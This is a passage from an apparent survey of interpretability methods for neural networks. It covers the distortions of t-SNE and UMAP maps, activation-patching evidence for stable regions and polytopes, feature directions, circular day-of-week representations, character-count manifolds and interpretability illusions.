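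Even a probe on the full vectors can miss information that a system uses. *Representation biases* gives the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, a method of calculating with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The system needs every intermediate result, but the encryption is designed to make them unreadable without the key, and a linear projection would show nothing recognisable. Such calculations are too slow for many practical uses, and there is no evidence that trained networks do anything similar. The example shows only that failing to find a representation with linear projections does not prove it is absent.

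## Two-dimensional maps made by t-SNE and UMAP

Two nonlinear methods, t-SNE and UMAP, can separate groups of activation vectors that overlap in a linear projection. They give every vector a point on a flat map, then move the points until vectors that are close neighbours in the layer tend to be neighbours on the map. The map often shows separate clusters. Some correspond to real groups in the layer, but the clusters' sizes, the gaps between them and occasionally their existence can result from the method or its settings.

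### Why the distances don't fit on a page

At most three points in a plane can all be the same distance from one another, while *n* dimensions allow *n* + 1. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, give the example of 11 equidistant points in ten dimensions, which no two-dimensional map can show faithfully. The activation space of a layer with 4,096 units can contain 4,097 such points. Much larger sets of points are nearly equidistant where distances concentrate around one value.

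A simple argument shows how large the distortion must be. Suppose the two closest points on a map are 1 apart, and draw a disc of diameter 1 around every point. The discs don't overlap, so *n* points cover *n* times the area of one disc. If the two farthest points are *D* apart, all the discs lie within a shape at most *D* + 1 across, which has at most (*D* + 1)² times the area of one disc. Therefore

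$$D\ge\sqrt n-1$$

In the earlier example of two round clouds in 4,096 dimensions, with 1,000 points from each, the largest distance between any two points is about 1.1 times the smallest, but on any flat map of those points the ratio is at least 43. Every method must therefore distort most of the distances, and t-SNE and UMAP prioritize preserving the short ones.

### How t-SNE makes a map

The algorithm first converts distances in the layer into neighbour probabilities. For each vector *xᵢ*, it places a Gaussian curve of width *σᵢ* on the vector and calculates

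$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp\left(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

This is the probability of choosing *xⱼ* as the neighbour of *xᵢ*. The researcher controls the widths through a single setting, the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each vector has. Its exact value is 2 to the power of the entropy of the probabilities in bits. For each vector, the algorithm searches for the *σᵢ* that produces the chosen perplexity, so vectors in crowded areas get narrow curves and isolated ones get wide ones. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical values.

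For the cat photograph at (1, 4), a width of 1 gives each of the other two cats a probability of almost 0.5 and the three trucks a total of about 0.00004. The perplexity is therefore about 2. If the researcher set it to 5, the maximum for six photographs, all five probabilities would have to be equal, so the trucks would count as the cat's neighbours as much as the other cats do.

The algorithm then averages the two probabilities for each pair and divides by the number of vectors, which gives a single value *pᵢⱼ* for the pair. On the map, it calculates a corresponding similarity from the positions *yᵢ*, but with a different curve:

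$$q_{ij}=\frac{\left(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\ne l}\left(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}$$

This curve, a Student t-distribution, is heavy-tailed, meaning that it falls off much more slowly than a Gaussian. It addresses what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. Doubling the radius around a point multiplies the available volume by 1,024 in ten dimensions but the available area by only 4 on a flat map, so the map doesn't have enough room for all the vectors at moderate distances. With a Gaussian curve on the map, the many weak attractions from these vectors would pull all the points together in the middle.

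The heavy tail of the t-distribution turns moderate differences between vectors into wide gaps on a t-SNE map. Two points whose similarity is a hundredth of the maximum are 9.9 units apart, whereas on a Gaussian map they would be 2.1 units apart. At half the maximum, the two distances are nearly the same, 1 and 0.8.

Finally, the algorithm moves the points to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of similarities,

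$$\sum_{i\ne j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Two points attract each other when *pᵢⱼ* is larger than *qᵢⱼ* and repel each other when it is smaller. Separating true neighbours on the map increases the loss much more than placing distant points together. A pair with *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.0001 adds 0.046 to the loss, while a pair with these values swapped changes it by only −0.0005, although the second pair's higher *q* leaves less similarity for other pairs.

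In van der Maaten and Hinton's version, the points start at random positions close together, and the algorithm adjusts them 1,000 times. For the first 50 adjustments, it multiplies every *pᵢⱼ* by 4. This step, called early exaggeration, pulls the points in each cluster tightly together so that clusters can move past one another. The divergence has many local minima, so different starting positions can lead to different maps.

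### How UMAP makes a map

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, derive their method from topology, but they also describe it as drawing a network of weighted links. The algorithm finds the *k* nearest neighbours of each vector and gives each link the weight

$$w_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\,d_{ij}-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

where *dᵢⱼ* is the distance from vector *i* to vector *j*, and *ρᵢ* is the distance from *i* to its nearest neighbour. The algorithm chooses *σᵢ* so that the weights of the *k* links add up to log₂ *k*. Because it subtracts *ρᵢ*, every vector has a link of weight 1 to its nearest neighbour, however far away that neighbour is.

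The link from *i* to *j* may have a different weight from the link from *j* to *i*. If the weights are *a* and *b*, UMAP combines them into a single weight, *a* + *b* − *ab*, which is the probability that at least one of two independent links exists. It then places the points in a starting layout calculated from the links, pulls linked points together in proportion to the weights of their links, and pushes points away from others chosen at random. These forces weaken until the layout settles.

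UMAP's two main settings are *k* and the minimum distance. A small *k* captures fine detail but tends to break the data into separate pieces, while a large *k* captures the broad shape but averages out the detail. The minimum distance, which McInnes and colleagues call "an essentially aesthetic parameter", controls how tightly points can pack together on the map, so tight groups there are not evidence of tight clusters in the layer.

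### Sizes, gaps and random clumps

Suppose a layer contains two distant clusters with the same arrangement of points, except that one is ten times as large. If the perplexity is well below the number of points in each cluster, t-SNE uses Gaussian curves that are ten times as wide for points in the larger one. The neighbour probabilities within the two clusters are then the same, so t-SNE tends to draw them at the same size. UMAP's *σᵢ* has the same effect.

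The gaps between islands are also unreliable. With a Gaussian of width 1, a vector 10 units away has a value of about 10⁻²², and one 100 units away has a value even closer to zero. Both values are too small to affect the map noticeably, so clusters 10 units apart can end up with the same gap as clusters 100 units apart.

*How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg et al., 2016) demonstrates these problems on simple artificial data. It also shows clumps in maps of purely random points, and shapes that change with the perplexity. In one test with three clusters of 200 points each (also described in Computer Vision News, 2016), a perplexity of 30 separated the clusters but did not give meaningful distances between them. The same perplexity applies to the whole dataset, so there may be no good value if the clusters have very different numbers of points.

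UMAP can also show apparent structure in noise, as McInnes and colleagues found when they applied it to points drawn uniformly at random from a cube and used small values of *k*, the number of neighbors. They warn that this is most likely with small, noisy samples. Making the same map from a null dataset, which has no clusters, would show how much of the pattern appears without them.

### Adding a constant to every squared distance

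A less obvious problem comes from the formula for t-SNE's neighbour probabilities. If the same constant *C* is added to every squared distance between different vectors, each term becomes

$$\exp\left(-\frac{d^2+C}{2\sigma^2}\right)=\exp\left(-\frac{C}{2\sigma^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The first factor on the right is the same for every neighbour of a given vector, so it cancels when the algorithm divides by the sum. The probabilities and their entropy therefore stay the same, and the search for the right perplexity ends at the same *σ*.

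For example, suppose a vector has two neighbours at squared distances of 1 and 9. With *σ* = 2, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. Adding 10,000 to both squared distances leaves these probabilities unchanged, so t-SNE receives the same input. Yet the farther neighbour was three times as far away as the nearer one before the change, and is only 1.0004 times as far away after it.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, turn this into a theorem about how well separated clusters are. They measure separation mainly with the silhouette score. For each point, *a* is the average distance to the rest of its own cluster, *b* is the average distance to the closest other cluster, and the score is

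$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The average over all points is close to 1 for tight, distant clusters and close to 0 when the distances within and between clusters are about equal. Bergam and colleagues prove that, for any dataset with a well-defined score and any fraction between 0 and 1, there is an impostor dataset with that fraction of the original score but exactly the same possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity. The possible maps are all the arrangements at which the forces balance, so the algorithm could stop there. Even a map with a perfect score of 1 can come from data with a score arbitrarily close to 0.

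Bergam and colleagues built an impostor dataset for measurements of 2,638 blood cells in 50 dimensions. Its map was almost indistinguishable from that of the real data, but the clusters in the impostor data were much less separated. The impostor kept the rank order of all the distances, so every cell had the same nearest neighbours as in the real data. Reducing data with PCA before using t-SNE, as many researchers do, breaks the exact equivalence. But in tests on two artificial clusters, Bergam and colleagues still found similar maps for data with very different scores.

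A companion theorem concerns data in which all distances are nearly equal. For any two possible maps, there are two datasets that produce them and whose corresponding squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 equidistant points and deliberately chose changes of no more than about 1% that produced strikingly different maps. The theorem does not show how often such small differences change the map in practice.

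UMAP is almost insensitive to the same change. With *k* = 3 and neighbours at distances 1, 3 and 5, the weights are 1, 0.41 and 0.17. Adding 10,000 to the squared distances changes them only to 1, 0.48 and 0.11. In Bergam and colleagues' test on the blood cells, UMAP produced much the same picture for the real data and the impostor, except that the islands were in different places.

### Whether the exaggeration is a mistake

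One way to construct an impostor is to add a coordinate for each vector, equal to √(*C*/2) for that vector and 0 for all the others. This increases the squared distance between any two vectors by *C*. The original coordinates are unchanged, so any boundary that separated the clusters before still separates them. The clusters in the map are therefore present in the data, although the map exaggerates their separation relative to the distances between vectors.

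Noise has a similar effect to these private coordinates. In two dimensions, the average squared distances for the two round clouds would be 4 within a cloud and 104 between them. The other 4,094 dimensions contain only noise and add 8,188 to both averages, which reduces the silhouette score to about 0.006. But anyone who knows the clouds' centres can still separate them almost perfectly, so a map that showed two islands would give a more accurate impression than the score.

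Bergam and colleagues acknowledge this possible benefit and credit John Lee and Michel Verleysen with independent work on the same property. When they mapped two Gaussian clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances between points became more alike as the dimension grew, but the maps barely changed. The correction is incomplete because noise doesn't add exactly the same amount to every pair. t-SNE removes the constant part but leaves the variation between pairs, which can still change which points are neighbours.

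There are also proofs that t-SNE finds clusters that exist in the data. *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) showed that t-SNE recovers well-separated clusters during early exaggeration. *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (Arora, Hu and Kothari, 2018) pointed out that this proof shows each cluster shrinking but doesn't rule out the clusters overlapping. It also gave conditions under which the final map keeps the clusters apart. Both results assume that the data has clear clusters, so they don't justify inferring such clusters from clear islands on the map.

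Data can have clusters even when its map shows no islands. Bergam and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Yang, Chen and Corander, who found real datasets with good clusters that t-SNE failed to show even after reasonable tuning. These datasets did not meet the proofs' conditions.

### Outliers and hubs

In t-SNE, the total similarity between each vector and all the others is at least 1/(2*n*), where *n* is the number of vectors. Van der Maaten and Hinton set this minimum so that isolated vectors would have a definite place on the map. As a result, an isolated vector must have some nearby points on the map, even if it has none in the layer.

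Bergam and colleagues measured how extreme an outlier is by dividing its gap from the other points by the diameter of those points (or by 1, if the diameter is less than 1). They proved that this ratio cannot exceed about 3.3 on any t-SNE map of a large dataset, whatever it was in the original data. In their experiments it was seldom above 0.2. On a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records with the others, while PCA kept most of them apart. A token with massive activations could also appear at the edge of an ordinary cluster on the map, even though its vector is far from all the others.

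A single vector in the middle of the data can distort the map more. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions and obtained a map with two clear islands. When they added one point at the overall average, it became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, an extreme case of a hub, and the two islands disappeared. A PCA plot of the same data hardly changed.

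They ran a related test on 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, which the language model RoBERTa had converted into vectors of 1,024 numbers. Adding 220 vectors made by averaging articles from different parts of the dataset halved the silhouette score of the topics on the t-SNE map. Adding 1,100 distant outliers did not lower the score, because t-SNE absorbed them into the existing layout. UMAP was less sensitive to a single central point, but many such points changed the shapes of its clusters, and it tended to place outliers deep inside them.

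### Starting positions and global layout

McInnes and colleagues argue that UMAP preserves more of the large-scale arrangement than t-SNE. In their maps of handwritten digits, similar digits such as 4, 7 and 9 formed neighbouring groups. They also found UMAP more stable when it was given only part of the data. A UMAP map of 5% of a dataset with a million cells was closer to the corresponding part of the full map than any t-SNE result was.

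Kobak and Linderman (2021) attributed UMAP's apparent advantage in preserving large-scale layout to its starting positions. Standard UMAP started from a layout calculated from the links between neighboring points, while standard t-SNE started at random. The two methods preserved the large-scale layout about equally well when both started from informative positions, and about equally badly when both started at random. Researchers can therefore improve a t-SNE map by starting it from the first two principal components, but its large-scale layout then depends partly on PCA and shares some of PCA's limitations.

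Better starting positions don't remove the distortion that a flat map requires. According to Bergam and colleagues, Chari and Pachter (2023) found high distortion and frequent errors in both neighbourhoods and clusters in maps of single-cell gene data. These methods prioritise short distances but don't guarantee that the map preserves them. McInnes and colleagues, who developed UMAP, advise that it may not be the best choice when the main interest is large-scale structure.

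The maps preserve local structure better in some datasets. Van der Maaten and Hinton mapped 6,000 handwritten digits, using a version of t-SNE that also drew on 54,000 others to calculate the neighbour probabilities. Labelling each digit by its nearest neighbour gave an error of 5.13% on the map and 5.75% in the original 784 dimensions, so the map kept the information about digits that the nearest neighbours contained. In maps of objects photographed from 72 angles, many objects formed closed loops, as they should. But when an object looked similar from the front and the back, the map bent its loop to bring those two views close together.

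### Maps of activations and dictionary features

A map of activations normally has one point for each input. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, used such maps to test whether images with similar activations have the same label. They trained LeNet, a small image classifier, to recognise handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy, then recorded its activations for 4,096 test images. In PCA plots, the images formed separate groups for the ten digits in a late hidden layer but not in the first layer. Hornischer and Leitgeb report similar results with t-SNE and UMAP.

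The groups in the late layer are convincing because they also appear in the PCA plot, and PCA, unlike t-SNE, cannot create a gap that isn't in the data. The contrast with the first layer is weaker evidence, because digits that overlap in a PCA plot may still be separable in the full layer. The researchers could also have tested their claim without a map by counting how often an image's nearest neighbours in the full layer share its label.

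In a map of sparse autoencoder features, each point represents a direction from the dictionary, not an activation vector. Templeton and colleagues, who found the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, used UMAP to display related features. They identified neighbouring features by the cosine similarity of the original direction vectors and used the map for browsing. A cluster of features about San Francisco shows that their directions are similar, but it does not show that the model uses them together or that the cluster is a single representation.

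Researchers can check how well a map preserves neighbours by counting, for each vector, how many of its ten nearest neighbours on the map are also among its ten nearest in the layer. With 10,000 vectors, chance would give an overlap of about 0.1%. A high overlap supports conclusions about which vectors are close in that layer, but only under the metric used to make the map.

Map coordinates are a poor way to recognise a representation when it recurs, because they depend on the other vectors in the sample and can change from run to run. The original t-SNE also has no rule for placing a new vector on an existing map, and in 2018 McInnes and colleagues had only experimental software for doing this with UMAP. A researcher has to compare a new activation vector with an earlier group in the layer's own activation space to find out whether it belongs to that group.

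## Experiments that change activations

Clusters and maps describe where activation vectors lie, but later layers may not use that arrangement. To test whether location matters, researchers use activation patching, in which they replace an activation vector partway through the network's calculation and let the remaining layers run. If the output depends on which region the vector occupies, moving the vector within that region should change the output little, and moving it across the boundary should change the output a lot. If the output depends on how far the vector extends along some direction, adding a fixed vector to it should have about the same effect from any starting point.

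### Stable regions

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved the last token's vector after the first layer of a language model. If two prompts produce the vectors *A* and *B* there, the replacement is

$$x(\alpha)=A+\alpha(B-A)$$

The researchers ran the rest of the model on the first prompt with 50 values of *α* between 0 and 1. Each time, they measured how far the final layer's vector moved from its original position and divided this distance by the distance at *α* = 1.

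In one pair, the prompts were "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". As *α* rose in the small model Qwen2-0.5B, the output changed little at first, then abruptly, then little again. Janiak and colleagues infer that each prompt's vector lies in a stable region, where small moves have little effect, and that the path crosses one boundary. For similar prompts, such as those ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was nearly straight, which they read as movement within a single region. This reading is less secure because the division makes every curve run from 0 to 1, so a straight line shows that the output changed at a steady rate, not that it changed little.

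The researchers then tested Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token extracts from English books. The median curve was nearly straight in untrained models and became steeper with training and with model size, so the regions can't come from the architecture alone.

However, they may follow words more closely than meanings. A change spread evenly along the path has a slope of 1 throughout, while a slope of 10 would complete the change in a tenth of the path. In Qwen2-0.5B, pairs whose steepest slope was below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, even when the texts had nothing else in common, and pairs with a slope above 10 ended in different tokens. After a single layer, a vector may carry little information besides its own token. Each test also replaced only the last vector, leaving the rest of the text unchanged.

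A network can produce plateaus even if its output depends on only one direction. Suppose the cat-and-truck network's output is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−5*t*</sup>), where *t* is the second activation minus the first. Moving from the cat at (1, 4) to the truck at (5, 1) lowers *t* steadily from 3 to −4, but the output is still 0.99 when *α* is 0.3 and falls to 0.01 by 0.55. So a direction followed by a steep threshold gives the same curve as two regions with a boundary.

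Better evidence for location comes from changing the starting point. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, pushed vectors in random directions. The output hardly changed at first when they started from a real activation vector (a plateau), but changed immediately when they started from a random vector. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial vectors by adding up directions from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and found no plateaus around these either. GPT-2 is therefore more stable around the vectors it produces than around these sums of dictionary directions. Either the dictionary misses something that later layers respond to, or the researchers combined its directions in ways that GPT-2 doesn't.

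Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, traced the effect through GPT-2 Large. Plateaus became flatter and boundaries sharper with each layer between the change and the measurement. The plateaus remained when the researchers held the outputs of the attention blocks constant along the path, but disappeared when they did the same to the MLP blocks, which process each token's vector separately.

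Moving an activation vector in a straight line can itself cause part of a jump. Halfway between two perpendicular vectors of equal length, the line is 29% closer to the origin than at its ends, and the vector's direction changes twice as fast. Shinkle and Heimersheim avoided both effects by moving the vectors along an arc, and still found the jumps.

### Polytopes within the regions

Each activation vector determines which ReLU units in the later layers are on, meaning that their total input is positive. All the vectors that turn on the same units form a polytope, and within it the rest of a ReLU network computes *Mx* + *c*, with fixed *M* and *c*. These polytopes are much smaller than Azhar's, which have boundaries only where the network's answer changes.

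In 2022, Black, Sharkey and colleagues proposed the polytope lens, which treats groups of neighbouring polytopes as the units of representation. They measured the density of polytope boundaries between the activation vectors of pairs of photographs in an image classifier. To do this, they counted the network units that were on for one photograph and off for the other, then divided by the distance between the vectors. The density was higher between photographs of different classes than between photographs of the same class. The difference was small but became more reliable in later layers. They also predicted that making a vector longer would change the network's label where boundaries were dense, but the label often changed where there were few boundaries.

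Paths through a language model's activation space cross far more polytope boundaries than stable-region boundaries. Along paths that seemed to cross one stable-region boundary, Janiak and colleagues found that hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign between the two ends. Shinkle and Heimersheim measured the density of polytope boundaries along paths in GPT-2 Large and found a moderate jump at the edge of the plateau. GPT-2's units switch on gradually, so they counted a unit as on whenever its output was positive.

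*On polytopes* argues that there are too many of these regions to list. Even a single layer that applies ReLU separately to each of *d* coordinates divides the space into 2ᵈ regions, one for each combination of positive and negative coordinates, which is about 10<sup>1233</sup> regions for 4,096 coordinates. The essay also argues that the shape of any one polytope is mostly noise. If someone approximates a sine curve with short straight lines between randomly chosen points, the length of one line reveals almost nothing about the curve, though the average density of lines may show where the curve bends most.

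This is a serious objection to treating a single polytope as a representation. If two prompts usually differ in hundreds of units, nearly every input probably has its own polytope, so sharing a polytope can't explain why the network treats similar inputs alike. A stable region avoids this problem by grouping many polytopes with similar outputs, but then the outputs define the region, and the polytope boundaries inside it hardly matter.

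### Twenty directions or a million places

Suppose a layer records twenty independent yes-or-no properties of a sentence, such as whether it is in French, whether it is a question and whether it is rude. If each property has its own direction *vᵢ*, the activation vector is

$$x=x_0+\sum_{i=1}^{20}s_i v_i$$

where *sᵢ* is 1 if the sentence has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Twenty directions are enough for all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, including combinations that never occurred in training. If every combination instead forms its own cluster, and each cluster is one representation, the layer needs 1,048,576 representations. Each of them carries twenty contents at once, and a list of clusters does not show what the French ones have in common.

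That many clusters would also be hard to find. Shafran and colleagues used 100 million activation vectors for each of their mixtures, and a sample of that size would give an average of 95 vectors per cluster. With thirty properties, there would be more than ten clusters for every vector in the sample.

A defender of location can reply that the region for French is one side of a flat boundary and contains many clusters. All 524,288 combinations that include French could lie on that side. This region identifies French as well as the direction perpendicular to its boundary does, so the counting argument works against clusters but not against all regions. The argument also assumes that the properties vary independently. If most combinations never occurred, a layer would need fewer clusters.

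To test the directional view, researchers subtract the average vector without a property from the average vector with it, then add the difference *v* to vectors from many other inputs. If the later layers computed only a weighted sum *w*·*x*, the effect would be the same from every starting point:

$$w\cdot(x+v)-w\cdot x=w\cdot v$$

Real networks do this only approximately. In the cat-and-truck network, adding the difference (−4, 3) to the truck at (5, 1) gives (1, 4), which is one of the cats. Adding it again gives (−3, 7), which a ReLU layer can't produce because its first activation is negative. A vector may also already be so far past a threshold that adding *v* has no further effect.

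*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether a model is more sensitive to directions for concepts than to mixtures of those directions. The researchers derived each concept's direction from at least 30 pairs of prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", by averaging the difference between the two prompts' activation vectors across pairs. They then rotated 30 activation vectors from web text towards the direction until the median effect on a late layer crossed a threshold.

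For mixtures of two directions, let *a* and *b* be the distances moved along each, as fractions of the distance that would cross the threshold along that direction alone. The researchers fitted the exponent *p* in

$$a^p+b^p=1$$

If *p* is 2, an even mixture must be followed just as far as either direction alone, so the model doesn't treat the concepts specially. If *p* is larger, a mixture must be followed farther. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B.

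| Type of direction | Average *p* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between matched prompts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder directions | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Directions optimised for a large effect (MELBO) | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Average differences between random pairs of texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

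The result for matched prompts also held in five other models, but the effect is modest. With *p* = 2.42, an even mixture has to go about 6% farther than either direction alone, whereas it would have to go 41% farther if the thresholds were completely independent. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim expect a larger effect along the model's true feature directions, because *p* fell towards 2 as they rotated their directions away from the original ones. They report that, in preliminary tests, searching for directions with a high *p* found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

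The effect of a direction still depended on the starting vector. At every angle, the wealth and gender directions had more effect than a random direction from at least 63% of the starting vectors, which leaves up to 37% as possible exceptions. Directions could also be combined. When the researchers turned a vector towards both poverty and femininity, Gemma continued "The other day I met someone who" with a story about a homeless woman. This is only one sample, but it is the kind of result one would expect from the counting argument.

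### Days on a circle

A single direction can't represent a quantity that returns to its starting point, such as the day of the week. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0), then Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and the step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding the same step to Thursday turns it 18 degrees back towards Wednesday. The day represented would therefore have to depend on position along a curve inside a small subspace.

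Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles for days of the week and months of the year. They grouped the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time, and examined the results with PCA. They called a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift could split it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. The circles scored highly on their measures of irreducibility.

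To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 problems about days and 125 of 144 about months, while Llama 3 8B solved 29 about days and 143 about months. For each layer, the researchers fitted a circle to the five largest principal components of the vector for the day named in the problem. They then moved the vector to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the problems.

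In the early layers, this had almost as much effect as replacing the whole vector with one from a problem about the other day. The researchers measured the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one. In layer 8 of Mistral, the average difference was −2.58, or odds of about 13 to 1 in favour of the new answer. With the autoencoder's circle instead, the average was −2.01, or about 7 to 1. The autoencoder's circle from layer 8 also worked in layer 6, with an average of −2.32, but the circle fitted directly in layer 8 failed there, with an average of 0.03.

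Engels and colleagues also moved the vector to positions inside and outside the circle. Mistral's most probable answer depended mainly on the angle, so each day seems to occupy a wedge of the plane. This doesn't show whether positions between days have their own meanings, because the answer has to be one of seven days and must therefore change abruptly at some angle. However, they found that "very early" moved a day's vector towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next, as would happen if the circle represented continuous time.

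### Seven places, one curve and another direction

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this idea on Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the vectors for each day over sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." and fitted a smooth closed curve, or ring, through the seven averages. They then moved vectors around the ring in equal steps at layer 2. The output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days.

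For each position, the researchers also calculated how strongly small changes in the layer-2 vector affected layer 28. This sensitivity was lowest at the seven days, and each area of low sensitivity extended outwards and inwards from the ring like a spoke. Wurgaft and colleagues had earlier found that behaviour changed smoothly along the ring. Gupta and colleagues could explain this, because they also found smooth changes when they moved the vector at layer 28. That layer is so close to the output that changing the vector changes the token scores almost directly.

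Their test of clock time compares moves along a curve and along a direction on the same task. The model had to predict an hour after prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the vector for "Wednesday" halfway along the ring to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A move of the same length in a random direction changed it by less than 0.03 hours. The researchers also compared late and early times to find a direction outside the ring's plane. A move of the same length along that direction made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

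Early and late times shifted the vectors slightly along the ring, as Engels and colleagues had found, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

Prompts that gave two days equal weight didn't produce vectors in the gaps between spokes either. The vectors moved 21–27% closer to the centre but stayed near one day's spoke. The researchers analysed the vectors near each spoke separately, because averaging the two groups together could have made them appear to lie in between.

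Even the places of the seven days are hard to find from absolute location. In 16-token extracts from web pages, vectors for the same day were typically scattered by 0.65 times the ring's radius, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days. Most of the scatter came from the rest of the text. For each extract, the researchers replaced the original day with each of the other six in turn, then subtracted the average of the seven vectors from each one. The typical scatter fell to 0.23, and seven separate clusters appeared. The context had moved all seven days together but barely changed their arrangement, so a day could be identified by its position relative to the other days in the same context.

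The evidence for separate days is strong, but it may not apply to other curves. Days have discrete names, and scores for weekday words accounted for much of the pattern in sensitivity. Excluding those words left a weaker pattern. Gupta and colleagues caution that researchers don't yet know whether low sensitivity reliably marks where natural vectors occur. Mistral-7B showed the same seven-part pattern, while in GPT-2 XL the pattern was clearest for changes along the ring.

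### Counting characters

A count with 150 possible values is a better candidate for a continuous curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track how many characters are already on the current line, though its input consists only of tokens.

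Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 vectors for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among these averages, which lay in order along a twisting curve. A weighted sum of the activations explained 98.5% of the variance in the count, but a linear prediction can be this accurate without the model storing the count along a straight line. They argue that a bending curve is a compromise between one dimension, which would not keep the counts distinct enough, and 150 perpendicular directions, which would waste space.

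Ten dictionary features followed the same curve. Each was active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and usually two were active at once. A small set of directions can therefore approximate the curve, and positions between two directions represent intermediate counts.

The researchers tested the subspace by removing it from an early layer. This greatly worsened the model's predictions when the next token was a line break, but not otherwise, unlike the removal of a random subspace of the same size. They also changed the count in a passage with lines of at most 50 characters. The last line already had 42 characters, and the next word was "aluminum", which would have brought it to 51 with the space. They replaced the activation vector *x* with

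$$x'=x-\mu_{42}+\mu_c$$

where *μ*<sub>c</sub> is the average vector for a count of *c*. The word would fit after a count of 41 or less, so a low enough *c* should make the model continue the line. Making the replacement at two tokens in three early layers, and only within the six-dimensional subspace, was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

The replacement experiment supports the claim that position in the subspace controls the decision. It is weaker evidence that the curve matters, because every replacement started from the same passage and the same count. If the curve matters, the vector that turns 42 into 52 should not turn 112 into 122, since the curve runs in a different direction at 112. Adding the same vector at many counts would test this.

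### Moves the network would not make itself

An intervention can change the output by creating a vector that the network never produces, such as the midpoint between the vectors for two days, or a vector whose remaining coordinates are all set to their averages, as in the experiment by Engels and colleagues. Such a test shows how the later layers would process the new vector, but they may never receive it in normal use. Moving vectors towards the centres of clusters raises the same doubt. To address it, Gupta and colleagues looked for natural inputs that fall in the gaps between days and found none, which strengthens their case that the gaps represent nothing.

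A subtler problem arises when an intervention works through a dormant pathway, a part of the network that could affect the output but normally doesn't vary. Suppose a layer has two units. The first is 1 for cats and 0 for trucks, but the next layer doesn't use it. The second is 0 for every photograph, and the output is equal to it. The vectors are therefore (1, 0) for cats and (0, 0) for trucks, and the output is 0 for both.

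Now suppose a researcher tests the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71). A cat's vector extends 0.71 along it and a truck's extends 0. Giving the truck's vector the cat's value means adding 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71), which produces (0.5, 0.5) and raises the output from 0 to 0.5. The direction distinguishes cats from trucks only because it includes the first unit, and it changes the output only because it includes the second. It therefore appears to be the network's representation of cats, even though nothing connects the two units when the network runs normally.

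Makelov and colleagues described this problem in 2023 and called it an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion would also rule out some intuitive and desirable explanations, and that the examples found in practice resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions. The objection to the definition is reasonable, since a direction can be genuine even if later layers ignore part of it. If the second unit also rose for cats, the diagonal would include a real pathway from the photograph to the output. A researcher can check whether a direction is genuine by removing the ignored part and testing whether the rest still varies with the property on natural inputs.

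Some methods are more prone to this error than others. In this example, subtracting the average activation for trucks from the average activation for cats gives (1, 0). Adding that vector has no effect on the output, which is the correct result. A method like MELBO, which searches for the direction that changes the output most, would select the dormant unit.

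## Finding the same representation in another network

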